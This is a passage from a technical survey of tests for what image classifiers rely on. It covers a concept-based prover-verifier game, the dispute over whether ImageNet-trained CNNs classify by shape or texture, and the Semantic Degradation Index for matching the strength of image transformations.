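The three-way game is hard to train on larger images. In 2023, Turan reported preliminary results on photographs of house numbers, in which the selected pixels generally covered the digit 1 that the classifier had to detect.

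*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) uses concepts instead of pixels in the game. For photographs, CLIP scores how well each image matches each word or phrase in a fixed list, and Merlin and Morgana each choose 32 of these scores. The table compares the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 with that of the two versions of the game. COCOLogic is a set of everyday photographs whose classes follow logical rules about the objects in them.

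| Dataset | ResNet-50 | Game with pixels | Game with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 15.3% | 83.3% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 35.1% | 67.0% |
| COCOLogic | 65.8% | 42.6% | 75.4% |

The pixel version was still at least 96% sound on all three datasets, but this means little when accuracy is so low, because a classifier that always answers "don't know" is perfectly sound. Much of the gain from concepts probably comes from CLIP, since a network that used similar concepts without the game scored 79.3% on CIFAR-100 and 69.0% on ImageNet. The concept version also doesn't identify a region of the image, so it can't replace a test that does.

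Turan and colleagues extend the bound to many classes by comparing each class with all the others, but they say that κ and α cannot in general be estimated from data. Precision is also hard to check directly, because CLIP's scores are continuous and almost never repeat exactly. They therefore use the theory to motivate their design and do not calculate the bound in their experiments.

The game prevents the choice of features from encoding the answer, but it doesn't remove misleading correlations from the data. If every boat in a dataset is on water and nothing else is, water has a precision of 1 and Merlin can show it as valid evidence of a boat. Turan and colleagues tested this kind of shortcut with computer-generated scenes of simple objects. When every training image contained the shortcut, accuracy with the game fell from 99.4% on images with the shortcut to 94.2% on images without it.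 The accuracy of a similar network trained without the game fell less, from 98.7% to 95.0%. After they added 105 training images without the shortcut, about 1% of the total, accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points with the game and 4.3 without it.

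## Comparing two features: shape and texture in ImageNet models

The tests so far measure whether one feature matters, but researchers often want to know which of two features matters more. The best-known dispute of this kind is whether networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects by shape or by texture. Between 2018 and 2026, one research group answered texture, a second answered shape, and a third answered texture again. Their tests measured different things and altered the images to different degrees. Neither shape nor texture is a set of pixels, so all these tests transform the image instead of masking a region.

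### Images with conflicting cues

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) first tested convolutional networks and people on black silhouettes and line drawings, which keep an object's shape but not its texture. The networks did much worse than people, but distribution shift could explain that.

Geirhos and colleagues therefore made more natural-looking images that contain both cues. They used a style-transfer program, which combines the outlines of one photograph with the surface patterns of another to produce, for example, a cat with elephant skin. They combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 texture images from the same 16 categories. All four networks had classified these originals correctly. Of the 1,280 combined images, 1,200 took their shape and texture from different categories.

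An answer can match the category that supplied the shape, the one that supplied the texture, or neither. The score, called shape bias, ignores answers that match neither:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Ten people had an average shape bias of 95.9%. The networks, all from 2015 or earlier, scored much lower: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. This network's shape bias was 81%, so the ordinary ResNet-50's low score came from its training data rather than its design.

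The shape bias score does not show how often a network recognises either cue. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, report a ResNet-50 with a shape bias of 19.5%. It gave the shape category for 11.7% of the images and the texture category for 48.4%, so about 40% of its answers matched neither. When they applied an edge filter to half of the training images, shape bias rose to 24.8%. Most of the increase came from texture answers falling to 38.9%, since shape answers rose only to 12.8%. If texture answers had stayed at 48.4%, shape bias would have been 20.9%.

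*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring shape recognition without setting it against texture. The researchers generated pairs of images from the same 16 square patches, arranged differently to show, for example, a wolf in one image and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit only if it classifies both images correctly, and guessing among the nine categories would achieve this about 1% of the time. Training on repainted images greatly raised shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. A high shape bias is therefore weak evidence that a network recognises the overall arrangement of an object's parts.

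### Preference and reliance

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that conflict images test which cue a network prefers when shape and texture indicate different classes. The preferred cue can differ from the one the network relies on more in ordinary photographs.

Suppose a network gives a class 3 points if the texture matches and 2 points if the shape matches, then predicts the class with the most points. For a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2. The network predicts the texture's class whenever texture and shape conflict, so its shape bias is 0%. But if the texture is removed from an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" still gets 2 points and every other class gets none, so accuracy doesn't fall.

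Now suppose that in 40% of the photographs the object is too far away for its texture to be visible. Removing texture still doesn't lower the network's accuracy, but removing shape reduces it to guessing on those 40%. The network therefore relies more on shape, even though it classifies by texture whenever the two conflict.

### Problems with the conflict images

Burgert and colleagues also question whether the conflict images measure preference fairly, because the texture cue contains more than texture. In one image that combines the shape of a boat with the texture of chairs, parts of the chairs' outlines are still visible. This problem follows from how Geirhos and colleagues chose some textures. For bottles, which have no distinctive surface pattern, they used photographs of many bottles side by side. A network that answers "bottle" may be recognising small bottle shapes.

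They also object that the texture covers the background as well as the object. Convolutional networks add up evidence from across the image, so this gives the texture category an advantage. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, had already tested this by fading the background to white. They used a network's internal features to measure whether it treated a conflict image as more similar to an image with the same shape or to one with the same texture. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the share of shape matches rose from about 2% with the full background to slightly over half with a white one. Some of the shape matches may have occurred because the shapes were in the same position in both images, since even untrained networks often matched by shape. However, all the networks still favoured shape when Tartaglini and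 colleagues placed the objects at random positions. The background therefore affects the result, although a white background also makes the object's outline easier to detect.

The third objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes of the categories, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape. Geirhos and colleagues found that people still leaned towards shape when instructed to answer by texture, but the icons could have influenced those answers too. Burgert and colleagues used written labels instead, but their experiment contained no conflict images, so it doesn't show how much difference the icons made.

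In March 2026, *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues) tested whether people can recognise both cues. Twenty-two people were asked to name the shape category and the texture category of conflict images. They were right about the shape 78% of the time and about the texture 42% of the time. Agreement between participants, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. So people may give a shape answer because they could not identify the texture, not because they preferred the shape.

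When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from all the ImageNet labels, the networks named the shape category for 4% of the images and the texture category for 21%. When they limited the choice to a preselected set of categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. Based on these averages, shape bias would be 16% with all the labels and 40% with the limited set, for the same networks and images.

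Kim and colleagues built a replacement for the conflict images in which each picture shows only one cue: either white outlines on black or rearranged patches from inside an object. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the conflict images and 0.49 on the new ones, where 0.5 means no preference. But the new pictures contain no conflict, so their score compares how well a network recognises each cue alone. The two cues also come from different categories, ten with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures. The score therefore doesn't show which cue a network follows when the two conflict, or how much it relies on either cue in an ordinary photograph.

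### Suppressing one feature at a time

To measure reliance, Burgert and colleagues weakened one feature at a time in 800 ordinary photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories. For texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, fading fine detail but keeping strong edges. For shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the patches. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the whole object, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up its parts. For colour, they converted the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people also classified the images, seeing each for a fifth of a second.

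The table shows people's and networks' accuracy on altered photographs as a share of their accuracy on unaltered ones. The two ResNet50s have the same design, but the second had a longer, more modern training procedure.

| | Texture filtered | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% | 92.4% |
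| ResNet50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 89.2% | 87.0% | 24.0% | 98.7% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the outlines of an object's parts, and are not inherently biased towards texture. Modern training reduced ResNet50's reliance on local shape, but newer networks such as EfficientNet can still have it.

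The photographs were mostly those that a ResNet50 had classified with the most confidence, so they may be unusually easy. However, the ranking was the same on average across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The average class kept 62% of its accuracy after filtering and 24% after the 6-by-6 shuffle, and the shuffle reduced accuracy more in 88% of the classes.

Shuffling also creates straight seams not found in ordinary photographs. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew the seams from a shuffled image onto the unshuffled one. With an 8-by-8 grid, the standard ResNet50 scored 54.0% with the seams alone and 6.9% with the patches shuffled, so the seams account for much, but not all, of the loss. For ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, the scores were 91.1% and 34.7%, so the seams mattered much less.

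The bigger problem is that the ranking depends on grid size. The standard ResNet50 lost far more accuracy to the 6-by-6 shuffle than to the texture filter, but more to the texture filter than to the 3-by-3 shuffle. A tester who used only the 3-by-3 grid would have concluded that texture matters slightly more than shape.

People's results give a rough idea of which changes are equally severe. People lost about 2% of their accuracy to the filter, 3.5% to the 3-by-3 shuffle and 24% to the 6-by-6 shuffle. The 3-by-3 shuffle is therefore the fairer comparison with the filter, and under those two changes the standard ResNet50 kept 83.2% and 79.5% of its accuracy. But people are not a neutral standard, because they may rely on shape themselves.

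### The Semantic Degradation Index

In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (July 2026), Jiang, Luo and colleagues point out that a fall in accuracy depends both on how much the network relies on a feature and on how much information about the class the transformation destroys. Their Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) estimates this loss of information without using people or neural networks, so that a tester can hold the loss constant.

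The calculation has three steps:

1. Describe each image by a fixed list of measurements, which record how strongly patterns of different sizes appear in each part of the image.
2. Use the unaltered images to find the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories. Each image becomes a point z in a space of at most 15 dimensions.
3. Place the altered images in the same space and measure how well separated the categories still are.

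Let category k have n_k images with mean position μ_k, and let μ be the mean of all the images. The between-class scatter S_B measures how far apart the categories are, and the within-class scatter S_W measures how spread out each category is:

S_B = Σ_k n_k ‖μ_k − μ‖²

S_W = Σ_k Σ_{i in k} ‖z_i − μ_k‖²

Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the separability is J = S_B / S_W. The index is the share of separability that the transformation removes:

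SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_clean

The invented example below has one dimension, two categories and two images in each.

| Images | Cats | Trucks | S_B | S_W | J | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0 and 2 | 8 and 10 | 64 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Blurred | 2 and 4 | 6 and 8 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Distorted | −1 and 3 | 7 and 11 | 64 | 16 | 4 | 0.75 |

Blurring moves the two categories closer together, while distortion spreads each one out. Both reduce separability by three quarters, so they count as equally severe on the index.

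Jiang and colleagues selected 800 photographs the same way as Burgert and colleagues. They weakened texture with Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, which shifts the points of a grid and stretches the image smoothly between them. They applied each at many strengths and plotted the networks' remaining accuracy against the SDI. Wherever the SDI values for blur and distortion overlapped, all five convolutional networks they tested kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion. This reverses the ranking that Burgert and colleagues found, and Jiang and colleagues take it as support for stronger reliance on texture.

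### Did matching reverse the ranking?

Jiang and colleagues matched the strength of the transformations and also changed which ones they used. They replaced patch shuffling with grid distortion because shuffling creates seams and mixes pieces of the object with the background. They also replaced the bilateral filter with Gaussian blur, which Burgert and colleagues had already used as a secondary test.

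The change in transformations may explain much of the reversal. Before any matching, Jiang and colleagues compared one typical setting of blur with one of distortion. Four of the five networks already lost more accuracy to blur. On average, the five kept 68.3% under blur and 72.3% under distortion. Only EfficientNet's ranking differed between this comparison and the matched one.

The next table compares the two studies. The texture score measures how much fine detail and local contrast remain, and the shape score measures how well the edges still match those of the original image. Both are 1 for an unaltered image.

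| Transformation | Study | Texture score | Shape score | Accuracy kept by ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | Burgert and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.80 | 79.5% |
| Gaussian blur | Jiang and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.68 | 64.1% |
| 6-by-6 shuffle | Burgert and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.18 | 27.6% |
| Grid distortion | Jiang and colleagues | 0.81 | 0.12 | 72.3% |

The later study used a stronger attack on texture than the earlier one, and its attack on shape reduced accuracy much less. The two ResNet50s may have been trained differently, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 27.6% and 72.3%. The shape score could not have been used to predict this gap, since it is slightly lower for distortion than for shuffling. The score compares edges at the same positions, so it also falls when edges only move. Jiang and colleagues show that shifting a photograph sideways by five pixels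 greatly lowers the score, even though the object is as recognisable as before.

The SDI has a similar weakness. Turning every photograph upside down destroys no information about the class, but it moves patterns to different parts of the image and would probably raise the SDI. The SDI therefore measures damage to one handcrafted description of the images, not the total loss of information about the class. A neural network may use information that this description leaves out, and blur and distortion may destroy different amounts of that information.

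Overfitting may also affect the index. Jiang and colleagues used the same 800 images to find the best-separating combinations of up to 512 summary measurements per image and to calculate J_clean. With so many measurements and so few images, some of the separation could be accidental, and even a harmless change to the images could then reduce it. Calculating J_clean on new photographs would show how serious this is. Three other measures of separation gave broadly similar results, but their agreement doesn't show that the handcrafted description is good.

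Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the transformations, networks, dataset and features they chose. They did not calculate the SDI for patch shuffling or the bilateral filter. If the networks still lost more accuracy to shuffling than to the filter at equal SDI, the change of transformations would be the main reason for the reversal. If they lost more to the filter, the earlier ranking probably came from applying the two transformations at unequal strength.

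### Matching the strength of interventions

A tester who wants to rank two features should match the strength of the interventions before comparing the losses in accuracy. Testing each feature at a single strength isn't enough, because making one intervention stronger can often reverse the ranking. A better test varies both strengths, plots accuracy against a common measure of damage to the image, and compares the curves only at levels of damage that both interventions reach. The measure should not come from the network under test, because it would then count the network's reliance on a feature as damage to the image.

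Since every measure of damage has flaws, the tester should try at least two, such as the SDI and human accuracy. Another option is to retrain the model on the altered images, which comes closer to measuring the information that remains in the data. The tester should also use at least two transformations for each feature. If the ranking of the features changes with any of these choices, the test has compared specific alterations, such as blur and distortion, rather than texture and shape.

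Comparing two networks under one transformation is easier because both receive the same altered images. *The Shape of Events* (September 2026) used both kinds of test on networks that had learned from event-camera data, which mainly records moving edges. These networks classified conflict images by shape more often than an ordinary network did, and their accuracy fell more sharply as the patches in shuffled images became smaller. The paper describes the first result as a shift in preference, not as proof of reduced reliance on texture. The second result is better evidence of greater reliance on shape, although the networks may also differ in how much the seams between patches affect them.

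This advantage disappears when the networks classify different kinds of image. Burgert and colleagues found that the texture filter reduced accuracy more for networks trained on aerial photographs than for networks trained on everyday photographs. But the same filter may remove more information about the class from a picture of farmland than from a picture of a dog, so the difference may come from the data as well as the networks.

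Comparisons between regions also need controls matched for size. Suppose masking dogs' heads lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points and masking their bodies, which cover four times as many pixels, lowers it by 30. If masking random regions lowers accuracy by 5 points when they are the size of a head and 25 when they are the size of a body, the loss specific to the head is 15 points and the loss specific to the body is only 5.
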